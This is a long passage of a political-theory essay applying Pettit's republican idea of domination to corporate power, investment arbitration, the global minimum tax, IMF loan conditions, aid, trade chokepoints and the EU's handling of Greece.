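A union like Deudney's offers the most security without a single sovereign, because members could defend one another and still restrain the central authority. Its common laws could also cover economic pressure. But it would be a government of sorts, and D would need protection from being constantly outvoted. Wood's global state could do more to protect D from the other three, but all four would then depend on whoever commanded the combined forces. If courts and public protest failed to restrain that authority, no one could turn to another state for help.

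The sceptic is therefore right that states cannot, at least for now, have the security that citizens of a well-run republic enjoy. It does not follow that a world government would free them, or that they are all equally unfree. A state with a reliable alliance is much freer than one that no ally will defend.

If the four states' shares were 70, 12, 10 and 8, the three weaker states could still act together to give the strongest more reason not to interfere. They could also stop it from playing them off against one another, but they could not control it. A global state or a mutually restraining union would help them only if the strongest state joined, and Wood concedes that superpowers may not want to join, because they have the most power to lose.

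## Corporations, markets and domination without a single dominator

A superpower can keep its advantage over weaker states by refusing to join them under a common government. A large company can have a similar advantage without territory or an army, because it can often choose which governments to deal with. Pettit counts companies among the agents that can dominate a people. His critics agree, but they think markets can also take away a people's freedom when no company or government is trying to.

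### How companies gain power over governments

The best-known source of this power is the threat to relocate. On Pettit's definition, a firm interferes with a government if it uses its departure as a penalty to change what the government decides. A firm that closes a factory because it loses money interferes no more than a citizen who emigrates. In 2021 the American state of Georgia considered a bill to give app developers a larger share of app-store revenue. Apple reportedly threatened to abandon economic projects there, and the bill failed.

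Companies can often influence policy without saying anything, as Ronzoni observed of governments that weaken their labour rules before companies ask them to. For example, a finance minister who wants to raise corporation tax by two percentage points might drop the idea before showing it to the cabinet because she believes the rise would make a company employing 8,000 people move abroad.

The minister could be wrong about whether the company can leave. In his 2026 paper, Pettit says that a dominating agent must know that it has the means to interfere. If the company could not leave, the minister has merely made a mistake, unless the company encouraged it by bluffing. If it could leave and knows this, its power over her government is real even if it has no plans to go.

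How easily a company can leave a country depends on how much it can take with it. A software firm can move much of its profit with some paperwork, but a mining company cannot move the ore deposit. The economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how bargaining power shifts to the host government once a foreign company has paid for a mine or a refinery.

Campaign money gives companies influence inside the state. Fairshake, a group funded mainly by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $130 million on the 2024 United States congressional elections, including some $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. It soon had more than $100 million ready for 2026. An offer of support is not interference in Pettit's sense, but the prospect of a well-funded opponent is a penalty, and legislators can see that risk without anyone contacting them. Lobbying is harder to classify. A lobbyist who supplies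 accurate figures gives officials reasons, while one who misleads them interferes, and a small ministry that depends on the industry for its figures may not be able to tell which is happening.

A company can also control a service that a state cannot do without. Ukraine's army has relied on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, since Russia invaded in 2022. In March 2025 Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the Ukrainian front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but added that he would never do so. Even if he keeps his word, Ukraine is in the position of a slave with a kind master. A government that comes to depend on one AI company could be in the same position.

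### Suing governments before arbitrators

Investment treaties help companies protect assets they cannot move. Under more than 2,000 such treaties, a foreign investor can sue a government for unfair treatment or for taking its property without compensation. The case goes to a tribunal, usually of three arbitrators, and each side appoints one. The tribunal cannot strike down a law, but it can award damages that courts in most countries will enforce. Governments can rarely start a case against an investor, and people affected by the investment, such as those who live beside a mine or breathe its smoke, have no right to take part.

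The tobacco company Philip Morris sued Uruguay in 2010 under the country's treaty with Switzerland. Uruguay had required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of each cigarette packet and allowed only one version of each brand. The company's annual sales, including excise taxes, were larger than Uruguay's whole economy. In 2010 the government said it might accept smaller warnings, but it kept the rules, and the foundation of the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg helped pay for its defence. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected the company's claims and ordered it to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs of about $10 million.

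Australia announced in April 2010 that cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packets. In early 2011 Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia, and the subsidiary then sued. *Voice, exit . . . arbitrage* argues that political scientists who study lobbying and threats to leave have overlooked a third method, setting up subsidiaries in other countries to take advantage of their rules. In 2015 the tribunal declined to hear the case because the company had restructured itself to bring it. Australia spent about A$24 million on the case and recovered roughly half.

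Both governments won, but other governments were following the cases. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it would introduce plain packaging, then waited for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law before passing its own in 2016. Togo, one of the world's poorest countries, also considered plain packaging but settled for printed warnings after Philip Morris told it that it could face heavy litigation.

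Researchers studying whether arbitration deters regulation have to look for laws that governments did not pass. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Nadine Scott (2016) interviewed about fifty people with inside knowledge of policymaking, mostly in the Canadian province of Ontario, and found that ministries had begun to vet environmental proposals for trade and investment risks. Carolina Moehlecke (2020) studied the spread of tobacco rules and found that while Philip Morris's cases were pending, governments were slower to adopt the kinds of rules it was challenging, though the effect was limited. Christine Côté (2014) compared health, safety and environmental rules across countries and found little sign of deterrence. The evidence is stronger for delay in particular disputes than for a general retreat from regulation.

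Investor-state arbitration is a difficult case for republicans because states agreed to it, and Pettit does not count limits that a state accepts for itself as domination. But many investment treaties protect existing investors for ten years or more after a state withdraws, so voters may be unable to escape terms that an earlier government accepted. Treaty partners can solve this by agreeing to end the protection. The United States and Canada did so for new investments when they replaced their trade agreement in 2020.

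### Why corporate tax rates fell

The Tax Foundation, an American research group, calculates that the average corporate tax rate across the world's countries fell from about 40 per cent in 1980 to about 24 per cent in 2020. Governments had several reasons for cutting rates, and some would have done so without competition from other countries. To isolate the effect of competition, Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano (2008) studied 21 rich countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries' average rate fell by one percentage point, a country typically cut its own by about 0.7 points. They found this response only among countries that let capital move freely, which suggests that the movement of capital, and not just a fashion for low taxes, was responsible.

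Competition for company profits can push countries to cut taxes without a threat from anyone. In an invented example, two countries each contain 100 million dollars of company profits and tax them at 30 per cent, so each collects 30 million. If one cuts its rate to 20 per cent and attracts 60 million of the other's profits, it collects 32 million and the other only 12 million. If the other matches the cut and wins the profits back, it collects 20 million. Each country now collects 10 million less than at the start, although each made a sensible choice at every step.

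Real governments have done better than this. Corporate tax revenue in rich countries has mostly held up as a share of national income, partly because governments removed deductions as they cut rates and partly because profits grew. But a government that wanted to keep both a high rate and its earlier level of investment may no longer have been able to.

### Pettit and his critics on structures

Pettit does not think that market competition by itself dominates anyone. For Pettit, "structural domination" means living under structures that make it easier for other agents to dominate. He accepts that changing these structures is often the first thing to do. But domination is wrong because it subjects a person to another's will, and a market has no will. Similarly, drivers heading home at the same hour can leave a woman stuck in traffic without any of them having power over her.

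Mark Rigstad objects that Pettit sees domination only where someone has done harm on purpose or through carelessness. He thinks Pettit therefore misses much of what makes the world economy unequal. He also thinks Pettit exaggerates how separate peoples are and how far a state can protect its citizens on its own.

Amy Allen starts from the position of women. As Buckinx and colleagues summarise her argument, domination has four dimensions, and Pettit's theory cannot account for all of them. One is arbitrary interference, his main concern. The others are control over which questions institutions consider, influence over what people want, and influence over the roles through which they understand themselves. Women in many countries may be worse off because of stereotypes, hiring habits and market pressures that people sustain without intending harm. These restrict women's choices even when no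 single person dominates them.

Two of Allen's dimensions apply well to tax. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has for decades been the main forum for international tax rules and has greatly influenced what governments discuss. Finance ministers may also come to see a low tax rate as a sign of good management, so that nobody has to press them to cut it.

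In the two-country example, Pettit's answer depends on whether the competing governments amount to a single agent. Like the neighbours who might attack the woman running in the park, they would need a shared goal and a plan for reaching it. They do not share a goal, because each would rather the other kept its rate high. So on his account neither people is dominated, even though neither can keep the tax it chose without losing revenue.

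He can still find many agents in real tax competition, including some companies that play governments off against one another and some strong states that resist common rules. A large country can also affect others without meaning to. A 2026 paper by Sebastian Dyrda and colleagues (excerpted in Speck 2026, *Dyrda et al.: Global Ripple Effects of Corporate Tax Reforms*) shows how multinationals carry the effects of one country's reform into others, using an economic model and data on companies' responses to the American tax cut of 2017.

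Some positions fall between these two. Gädeke (2019) holds that domination requires an agent, but that the agent's power must depend on a structure. This fits the company that frightens the finance minister, since its power depends on rules that let capital leave. Other republicans say that the labour market as a whole can dominate workers, because they may leave any one employer but must work for someone. Bryan defends a version of this claim in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, but he thinks its supporters have not made clear what it means to have no reasonable alternative. The same question arises for a small country that can turn away any one investor but not all of them.

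The critics are right that Pettit's list of agents doesn't capture everything that is wrong. In the example, both peoples have lost control over a decision without anyone else gaining it. Pettit has reason to care about this, because he values a state's freedom for the sake of its citizens' control. But calling the loss "domination" is misleading, because it suggests that the remedy is to restrain someone, whereas the two governments need a way to bind themselves jointly. If every unplanned restriction counted as domination, the word would also no longer distinguish a slave from a driver in a traffic jam.

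### The 15 per cent minimum tax

The global minimum tax is the most ambitious attempt so far to bind governments in this way. It applies to multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million. If such a company makes 100 million dollars in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent, it owes a top-up of 10 million to reach the 15 per cent minimum, leaving aside an allowance for staff and physical assets. The low-tax country may collect the top-up itself. If it does not, the parent company's home country may, and if that country also declines, other countries where the group operates may collect it.

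The design of the global minimum tax largely removes the temptation to drop out that weakens most blocs. Each state in a boycott gives something up to protect the others, but a tax haven that ignores the minimum lets another government collect the revenue. Havens have responded as the designers hoped. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in Speck's *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (2026), and Guernsey's treasury chief says that fewer than 10 per cent of multinationals are leaving because of the increase. Ireland expects €5 billion from the top-up next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to The Irish Times' *OECD 'top-up' corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). Poorer countries are taking part too. *Indonesia introduces administrative framework for global minimum tax* (Cakra and Nugroho,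 2026) describes Indonesia's filing and enforcement rules.

The United States was a harder problem, because other countries could have collected top-ups from American companies whether or not Washington took part. President Trump withdrew American support in January 2025, and the G7 promised an exemption that June. The 147 members of the OECD's wider tax forum added the exemption to the rules in January 2026, when they adopted a "side-by-side" package. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* (2026) reports that Trump has since dropped his threat of retaliation and that other countries have carried on with the tax.

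Under the package, groups with an American parent still pay the top-up if the country where they earn the profit collects it, so an American company gets no special rate on its Irish profits. But if a low-tax country does not collect the top-up, no other government may do so, as one could for a German or Japanese group. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, at a rate a little below 15 per cent. It applies to those profits as a whole, so high taxes in one country can offset low taxes in another.

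The bloc has held against the havens but gave way to the United States, its strongest opponent. The compromise was probably better than letting the tax collapse, since dozens of countries are still collecting it. In republican terms, however, the United States obtained its exemption by threatening others, and the governments that gave way could not have imposed the same terms on it. Companies from other countries now have a reason to ask for similar treatment or to prefer an American parent company.

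It is too early to say how far tax competition has slowed. Governments can collect the 15 per cent and return some of it to companies as subsidies. John Vella of Oxford University told the Financial Times that the longer-term effects would become clear only over the next few years, and the OECD's members plan to review the side-by-side arrangement by 2029. In *The future of US international corporate tax reform*, Clausing (2026) proposes that the United States bring its corporate tax closer to the international effort, but no other government can make it do so.

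## Debt, aid and trade dependence between states

The United States won its exemption from the minimum tax by threatening retaliation, which clearly counts as interference under Pettit's theory. Lending is harder to classify because the borrower usually asks for the money and may refuse the terms.

Suppose a country has enough foreign currency left for six weeks of fuel and medicine, and a lender offers it 3 billion dollars if it ends its fuel subsidy. The government could decline and be no worse off than before, so this looks like one of the ordinary offers that Pettit considers harmless. But the lender is deciding the country's fuel policy by taking advantage of its need, which makes this look like an offer that nobody could refuse. Pettit does not explain how to distinguish the two kinds of offer.

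Suppose going without a loan would cost a country 10 billion dollars. It will accept any conditions that cost it less than that, whether they concern fuel or foreign policy. If another lender offers the same loan on conditions that cost only 2 billion, the first lender cannot impose conditions that cost more than 2 billion. How harsh a lender's conditions can be therefore depends on the borrower's next best option. If the lenders agree to set the same conditions, the borrower is as exposed as if there were only one.

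A lender's power to dominate a borrowing state depends first on whether the state has other, independent lenders. It also depends on who writes the loan conditions, because a state that drafts its own reform plan is closer to one that signs a treaty than to one that takes orders. The borrower has more control if it can contest the conditions before someone other than the lender. Public rules that bind the lender stop it from asking more of a government it dislikes.

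Timing complicates this, because most crisis loans arrive in instalments. Once a government has raised taxes and planned its budget around the next payment, it can no longer return to its position before the offer. A lender that then attaches a new condition to the payment is penalising the choice to refuse that condition, even if the government could have refused the original loan.

### What the IMF asks of borrowers

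The IMF lends to members that cannot pay for imports or service their foreign debts. Every three or six months, it checks whether they have met its conditions before it pays the next instalment. In *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016) extracted 55,465 conditions for 131 countries from 4,590 loan documents. The Bretton Woods Project's *New IMF conditionality database launched* (2017) describes a later version of the database, which goes back to 1980 and holds 58,406 conditions.

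A quantitative condition on an IMF loan sets a target, such as a limit on government borrowing, and lets the government choose how to meet it. A structural condition specifies how, such as by selling a state company. Kentikelenis and colleagues define policy space as a government's ability to choose its own instruments, so structural conditions reduce it more. Until the 1980s the IMF mostly used quantitative conditions. The average number of structural conditions then rose to about 16 per country per year in 1998 and 1999, settled at around 12 and fell sharply in 2008. By 2014 the average was back at 12.1, although Christine Lagarde, then head of the IMF, said of structural adjustment that year, "We don't do that any more." The median number of conditions of all kinds in 2014 was 44, slightly above its level in the decade before the financial crisis.

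The researchers found no IMF condition in the last ten years of their data that required a country to free capital movements, a reform the IMF had once favoured. But more than half of programmes still required changes to state-owned companies.

Counting conditions is a crude method, as Kentikelenis and colleagues acknowledge, since an order to privatise a company counts the same as one to introduce a new tax. *IMF Austerity Since the Global Financial Crisis* (2020) instead measures how much fiscal tightening each loan required between 2008 and 2018. A count also does not show that conditions change what governments do, because a country in crisis might have to cut spending anyway. Stephanie Rickard and Teri Caraway (2014) found that borrowers cut spending on public wages only when the programme included public-sector reforms, which suggests that the conditions had an effect beyond that of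 the crisis itself.

Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs* summarises Tim Hirschel-Burns and Marina Zucker-Marques's review of 21 recent studies. They conclude that IMF programmes have become better at raising growth but are associated with more poverty, inequality and newborn deaths.

Most governments that turn to the IMF have few other lenders. Private investors have usually stopped lending by then, and creditor governments generally insist on an IMF programme before they reduce old debts. China and the Gulf states have rescued some countries, but they choose whom to help.

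A government borrowing from the IMF negotiates with an official called the mission chief, then signs a letter listing the loan's conditions. Lang (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, compared the conditions each chief set with what the IMF would normally ask of similar countries, and found that the chiefs' own economic leanings affected the terms. A government may therefore face a harder programme because of which official is assigned to it.

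A borrowing government can ask the IMF's executive board to waive a loan condition, but the board acts for the lender, and no independent tribunal hears appeals. An evaluation office can criticise programmes but not change them.

*The lender that governs*, a critical commentary in Dawn, points out that under the IMF's own guidelines, conditions should be few and closely tied to the borrower's shortage of foreign currency. The IMF judges whether it follows these guidelines, and for its latest review it sought the views of borrower governments, companies and campaign groups (IMF 2026). But Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques found that countries aligned with the IMF's Western shareholders were more likely to get loans on lighter terms. A lender that relaxes its rules for favoured countries does not meet even Lovett's standard, which requires only effective rules that everyone knows.

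### Sri Lanka after its default

Sri Lanka stopped paying most of its foreign debts in April 2022. Tax cuts in 2019 had reduced government revenue, the pandemic had kept tourists away, and the country could no longer buy enough fuel and medicine. In July crowds occupied the residence of President Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who fled abroad. India provided about $4 billion in credit and other help that year, but this was not enough to replace IMF lending, and creditors would not renegotiate the old debts without an IMF programme. In March 2023 the IMF approved about $3 billion over four years. Between 2022 and 2024 the government raised value-added tax from 8 to 18 per cent and agreed to set electricity prices high enough to cover costs.

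Anura Kumara Dissanayake won the presidency in September 2024 after promising to renegotiate the IMF programme, and his alliance then won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament. He obtained some relief for income tax payers but kept the main targets. In January 2025 the electricity regulator cut prices by about 20 per cent. The IMF wanted prices to cover costs again before it paid the next instalment. The regulator raised them by 15 per cent in June, and the IMF's board released the money in July.

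There was a good case for the price increase, because the state electricity company's losses had helped to cause the crisis. Sri Lankans might have accepted the increase from a government that was free to refuse it. But although they had given their government an unusually large majority, it could not keep the lower price without risking the loan. Greek voters had run into a similar limit with their lenders in 2015.

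The next shock came from abroad, when the price of crude oil in rupees rose by 54 per cent between late February and early May 2026, as Hiru News reported. The IMF cut its forecast of Sri Lanka's growth that year from about 4 per cent to 3. After a staff visit in September, the IMF (2026) announced that talks would continue on the policies needed to complete the programme's seventh review. By early December the board had completed it, although Sri Lanka had missed a key target for its reserves, according to Daily FT's *Govt. says IMF review shows economy stable* (2026). Completing the review was reasonable after such a shock, but until the board decided, ministers had to plan without knowing whether it would be reasonable.

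### Lenders' reasons and borrowers' consent

Defenders of the IMF reply that no lender can do without conditions and that borrowers agree to them. The IMF lends from a common pool, so a country that fails to repay leaves less for other countries in crisis. A government that could go on doing whatever caused its crisis would soon need another loan. Governments also apply for these loans and sign the letters of intent themselves.

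Pakistan is a good test of how much a government's signature on a loan agreement proves. In 2026 the IMF added 11 conditions to Pakistan's loan at a review, bringing the total to 55, according to Samaa TV's *IMF imposes 11 new conditions on Pakistan*. After an earlier review of the same loan, the finance ministry had denied that the IMF was imposing its ideas and said that many conditions came from reforms the government had already begun, according to Dawn's *Finance ministry claims many MEFP actions stem from reforms already initiated*.

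Pakistan's government may well have wanted the IMF's conditions. The political scientist James Vreeland argued in 2003 that governments sometimes do, because an outside lender helps them overcome opponents at home. But even then, the country's citizens may not have consented. One of the 2026 conditions required parliament to approve a budget "in line with IMF staff agreement", according to The Standard's *IMF Unveils New Structural Benchmarks for Pakistan* (2026). Members could still vote against the budget, but only by putting the loan at risk, which Pettit would count as a penalty on their choice.

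A lender's need to be repaid justifies only some loan conditions. Targets for reserves and deficits are obviously connected to repayment. It is harder to see why repayment required Kosovo to sell its state telephone company or Armenia's parliament to change the rules on social issues, both of which Kentikelenis and colleagues found among the IMF's conditions.

Consent would count for more if borrowers could withdraw it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives someone else the key to her alcohol cupboard but can have it back on a day's notice. Brazil and Argentina did something similar around the end of 2005, when they repaid the IMF early after several years of strong exports. Sri Lanka did not have that option in 2025. Whether the same contract is harmless or dominating can therefore depend on whether the borrower is able to leave it.

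The IMF's Flexible Credit Line, which began in 2009, fits republican demands better than other IMF loans. A country with sound policies qualifies in advance and can then draw the money without further conditions. However, the countries that qualify are the ones least likely to need it. For the others, an independent panel to hear complaints about loan conditions would be a modest start. The World Bank has had such a panel for its projects since the 1990s.

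### Benefactor domination

A government that receives a grant has nothing to repay, but it also has no contract to rely on. Pettit calls the resulting danger benefactor domination and argues that states should give aid together to prevent it.

For two decades the United States was by far the largest donor to HIV programmes abroad, eventually supplying about 70 per cent of international funding for them. In January 2025 the new Trump administration froze nearly all foreign aid. By March it had cancelled more than 80 per cent of the programmes of USAID, its main aid agency, and in July it closed the agency. Clinics in several African countries laid off staff or shut. American charities and contractors sued in American courts, but patients and health ministries abroad had no comparable way to object. On the republican account, the recipients had depended on the will of the US government throughout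 the years when the money was arriving, even though earlier presidents had not meant to dominate anybody.

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria comes close to the joint giving that Pettit recommends. On its board, donors have the same number of votes as the countries and communities that carry out the programmes. Recipients therefore have some control over how the Fund spends its money, but not over how much it receives. The United States has provided about a third of the Fund's money, and in November 2025 it pledged $4.6 billion for the next three years, down from $6 billion. It has also turned to separate health agreements with individual countries, beginning with Kenya that December. Kenya's High Court suspended the agreement's provisions on sharing health data within days.

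Pettit's rule needs a supplement to make donors' promises last. Since 2006, for example, the International Finance Facility for Immunisation has sold bonds against donor governments' pledges, some of which run for twenty years. These pledges are legally binding, so a new government cannot easily cancel them.

If every donor gives through one organisation, a government that falls out with it has nowhere else to go. The political theorist Robert Taylor's *Donation without Domination* (2018) favours competition, proposing that the state regulate and subsidise many independent sources of support for the poor. Between states, nobody could do the regulating, and it is doubtful that large private donors would be an effective counterweight. Blunt's *The Gates Foundation, global health and domination* (2022) makes a republican case against one of them. Competition would suit a country that several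 powers want to court, but a poor country that nobody needs would do better with a secure right to a share of a common fund.

### Trade and the control of hubs

Both sides gain from trade, but one may need it far more. The economist Albert Hirschman showed in 1945, drawing on Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe, that a country gains influence over a partner that would find it hard to do without their trade. If two countries exchange goods worth 10 billion dollars, that trade equals 1 per cent of a 1,000-billion-dollar economy but 20 per cent of a 50-billion-dollar one. The larger country can threaten to stop trading, and the smaller one can hardly make the same threat credibly.

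The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended this idea in 2019 from pairs of countries to networks. They use the term "weaponized interdependence" for what happens when payments, energy or technology pass through a few hubs and one state has authority over a hub. That state can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. It can also monitor everyone who uses the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

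SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages banks use to arrange payments across borders. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained records from SWIFT, which gave the United States the means for invigilation in Pettit's sense. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. SWIFT then disconnected several Iranian banks, although the European Union opposed the sanctions. European governments set up a separate payment channel, which completed one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

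China also has a hub, since it makes about nine-tenths of the world's rare-earth magnets, which go into car motors, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, after President Trump imposed steep tariffs on Chinese goods, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth metals and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers in several countries had to pause production. In late September the United States extended its export controls, which already covered advanced AI chips, to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced that some goods made abroad would also need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Trump then threatened a further tariff of 100 per cent.

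Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce on 30 October. The United States cut one of its tariffs on Chinese goods from 20 to 10 per cent and suspended the September rule for a year. China suspended its October rules for a year and promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans annually for three years. Both had reason to stop because each could badly hurt the other. Indian and European manufacturers had also needed Chinese licences, but their governments had no part in the settlement.

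Countries without a hub had to rely on their other customers. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian goods and demanded that Brazil end the trial of its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, for plotting a coup. Brazil, which sent only about an eighth of its exports to the United States, refused, and its Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro in September. In November, while Americans were complaining about grocery prices, Trump lifted the extra tariff on Brazilian coffee, beef and some other foods.

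Switzerland depended more on American buyers and faced a tariff of 39 per cent from August. In early November a group of Swiss business leaders visited the White House with gifts including a Rolex desk clock and an engraved gold bar. Ten days later the two governments announced a rate of 15 per cent. In return, Switzerland would cut its tariffs on various American goods, and Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States. Although Switzerland is one of the richest countries, it is hard to argue that its representatives were passing the straight-talk test.

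In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind these tariffs did not authorise them. American importers and state governments had brought the cases, so Brazil and Switzerland benefited from a check they did not control. The administration quickly imposed new tariffs under another law.

Governments that fear such pressure try to need other countries less, which can make the rivalry worse. *Taking Back Control* (Jubb 2023) revives an idea that the historian István Hont, following David Hume, called jealousy of trade. On this view, economic competition sharpens political rivalry between states, and governments then reorganise their societies to keep the state strong, which makes the competition fiercer. In 1800 the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte proposed a state with no foreign trade at all. Most countries are too small for that, but many could spread their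 trade among more partners, as Brazil had. This does not work for goods like rare-earth magnets until another producer learns to make them in quantity, which may take years.

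## The European Union as a test

Countries that depend on trade with one another can try to govern it together. The 27 members of the European Union (EU) have gone further in this than any other group of independent states. They share a market and a court whose rulings bind them all, and most share a currency. If common institutions can stop stronger states from dominating weaker ones, the EU should provide evidence of it.

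### One European people or several

The British political theorist Richard Bellamy has developed a republican defence of such a union. In *‘An ever closer union among the peoples of Europe’*, Bellamy (2013) argues that people can fairly take decisions by majority vote only if they have roughly equal stakes in those decisions, some sense of being a single public, and no lasting split into blocs with opposed interests. He thinks Europeans as a whole meet none of these conditions. Fewer than 15 per cent consistently call themselves Europeans, while about 40 per cent give only a national identity, and no important newspaper or broadcaster reaches the whole Union. Under a government elected by all Europeans, some peoples would probably become permanent minorities.

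Bellamy's alternative is republican intergovernmentalism, in which governments make common rules as equals and each needs its own citizens' consent to what it agrees abroad. A government would dominate foreigners if it could impose its terms on the other governments, and would dominate its own citizens if it used meetings in Brussels to get around its parliament. Bellamy requires the members to be democracies, to control the union jointly, to treat one another's citizens without discrimination and to belong by choice.

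The political scientist Kalypso Nicolaïdis helped to make "demoicracy" the usual name for a union of this kind, and Ronzoni's account of solidarity among peoples takes the idea from her. In *The Idea of European Demoicracy*, Nicolaïdis (2013) warns that large states may dominate small ones, which she calls horizontal domination, and that the centre may dominate the members, which she calls vertical domination. She recognises that Europeans may have to accept some of one kind to limit the other. Bellamy relies mainly on governments and parliaments, whereas Nicolaïdis puts more weight on mutual recognition, in which countries accept one another's rules and institutions without merging them.

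The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wants a stronger centre. During the debates on a European constitution in the early 2000s, he argued that Europeans could become one people through shared politics. His later proposal, in *Democracy in Europe* (2014), also keeps the national peoples, basing the union on a "doubled" sovereign in which each person counts both as a European citizen and as a member of a national people. The European Parliament would gain the right to propose laws, and both it and the governments would have to approve laws in every policy field. In *Europe's Post-Democratic Era* (The Guardian, 2011), he argued that solidarity among citizens should expand along with their common institutions, though Bellamy doubts that it will.

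### What the voting rules protect

Member states decide some matters unanimously, including treaty changes, the admission of new members, taxation and most foreign policy. This protects each state against unwelcome change, but it cannot help a government that needs the others to act.

Most other laws pass by qualified majority, which requires the agreement of at least 55 per cent of the governments (now 15), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Neither the five most populous countries nor the fifteen smallest can therefore impose a law on the other group. The five have about 66 per cent of the people but need ten more governments, while the fifteen have only about 14 per cent of the people. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47 per cent, enough to keep a proposal below the 65 per cent threshold, but they cannot block a law alone because the treaty requires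 at least four governments to do so. Bellamy notes that in practice ministers usually keep negotiating until they reach a consensus.

National parliaments may object that a proposed law concerns something the member states could do well enough themselves. Each parliament has two votes. If a third of the votes go against a proposal, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, must review it. If more than half go against it and the Commission persists, either 55 per cent of the governments or a majority in the European Parliament can reject it. In the procedure's first fifteen years, parliaments reached the lower threshold three times and never reached the higher one.

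National parliaments can object to proposed EU laws, but a dispute over strikes shows how little this does against vertical domination. In 2004 Swedish unions blockaded a building site to make a Latvian company, Laval, sign a Swedish wage agreement. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2007 that the blockade had breached the company's freedom to provide services. Bellamy thinks that judgments like this upset a balance between workers and employers that citizens have negotiated at home. In 2012 the Commission proposed a law on the right to strike, but parliaments objected that the EU should not regulate strikes, and the Commission withdrew the proposal. The 2007 ruling stood, because governments can reverse the Court's reading of the treaties only by amending them unanimously.

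In *A European Association of Democratic States*, Bellamy favours the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's suggestion that a large majority of governments could set aside a judgment of the Court. He would also let a third of the members in a quarter of the national parliaments propose laws, so that opposition parties could campaign for a different European policy and not only for or against the EU. Overriding the Court is risky because it also protects people from their own governments, but a government seeking an exemption for bad reasons would have to persuade most of the others.

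Members may also leave. Nicolaïdis welcomes this right because it keeps each people's consent from being given once and for all.

### Greece and its lenders

Greece adopted the euro in 2001. In October 2009 a new government under George Papandreou announced that the budget deficit was about twice as large as its predecessor had forecast. Investors soon demanded interest rates that Greece could not afford, and without its own currency it could neither devalue nor print money. In May 2010 the other euro countries and the IMF promised loans of €110 billion in return for deep spending cuts. Much of the money went to existing creditors, including French and German banks.

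At the end of October 2011, Papandreou called a referendum on the terms of a second bailout. Within days the French and German leaders told him that Greeks would in effect be voting on whether to keep the euro, and that Greece would receive no more money until the vote. He dropped the referendum and resigned the following week. The Nation's *The Good European* reports that Habermas agreed with a German newspaper editor who called the affair an "abandonment of European ideals".

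By 2013 the Greek economy had shrunk by about a quarter, and more than a quarter of the workforce was unemployed. In January 2015 voters turned to Syriza, a left-wing party whose leader, Alexis Tsipras, promised to end the cuts and keep the euro. Months of talks failed. On 27 June Tsipras announced a 5 July referendum on the lenders' latest terms and urged people to reject them. The other eurozone finance ministers refused to extend the rescue programme, which expired on 30 June. On 28 June the European Central Bank (ECB) froze the level of the emergency credit that kept Greek banks supplied with cash. The banks closed, customers could withdraw only €60 a day, and Greece missed a payment of about €1.5 billion to the IMF.

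In the referendum, 61 per cent voted No. Eight days later, after an all-night summit, Tsipras accepted a programme at least as strict as the one voters had rejected. Greece had to raise value-added tax, reform pensions and place state assets in a fund meant to raise €50 billion. It also had to agree draft laws in the relevant areas with its lenders before showing them to the public or parliament. Germany's finance ministry had suggested that Greece might otherwise leave the euro for five years. The Greek parliament passed the first measures that week, with opposition support, and in August the euro countries approved loans of up to €86 billion. Tsipras won another election in September, and the programme ended in 2018.

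Greece had the same formal power as Germany to veto a new loan from the euro countries' rescue fund, but a veto was useless to a government that needed the loan. The ECB's power was even harder to check. The governor of the Greek central bank had one seat among 25 on its council, and no Greek institution could make it restore the flow of credit before the banks ran out of cash. Ireland had been in a similar position in November 2010. The ECB's president wrote that it would authorise further emergency credit only if Ireland asked for a rescue programme, which Ireland did two days later.

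The lenders had a case. Several of their parliaments voted on the Greek loans, as republican intergovernmentalism recommends. The taxpayers at risk included Slovaks, who were poorer on average than Greeks, and Greek governments had published false budget figures for years. No people has a sovereign liberty to borrow another people's money, so refusing a loan does not dominate anyone.

But besides refusing a loan, the lenders and the ECB could close the country's banks and perhaps force it out of the euro, although the treaties contain no procedure for leaving the euro without leaving the EU. The requirement to clear draft laws with the lenders also went beyond securing repayment. In 2013, Bellamy had already described the euro rescues as a system in which creditor states dominated debtor states. In *Europe's democracy trilemma*, Nicolaïdis and Youngs (2014) warned that imposing conditions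 on particular countries undermined the idea of a common polity, whose members are supposed to own their commitments jointly.

Habermas's proposal would give Greeks representatives in a parliament with real power over the euro. Greece would have few seats, since it held only 21 of the European Parliament's 751 in 2015. But its members could look for allies in other countries' parties, whereas a Greek finance minister faced colleagues who were each defending their own taxpayers. Greece would still have to accept the result if its members lost the vote.

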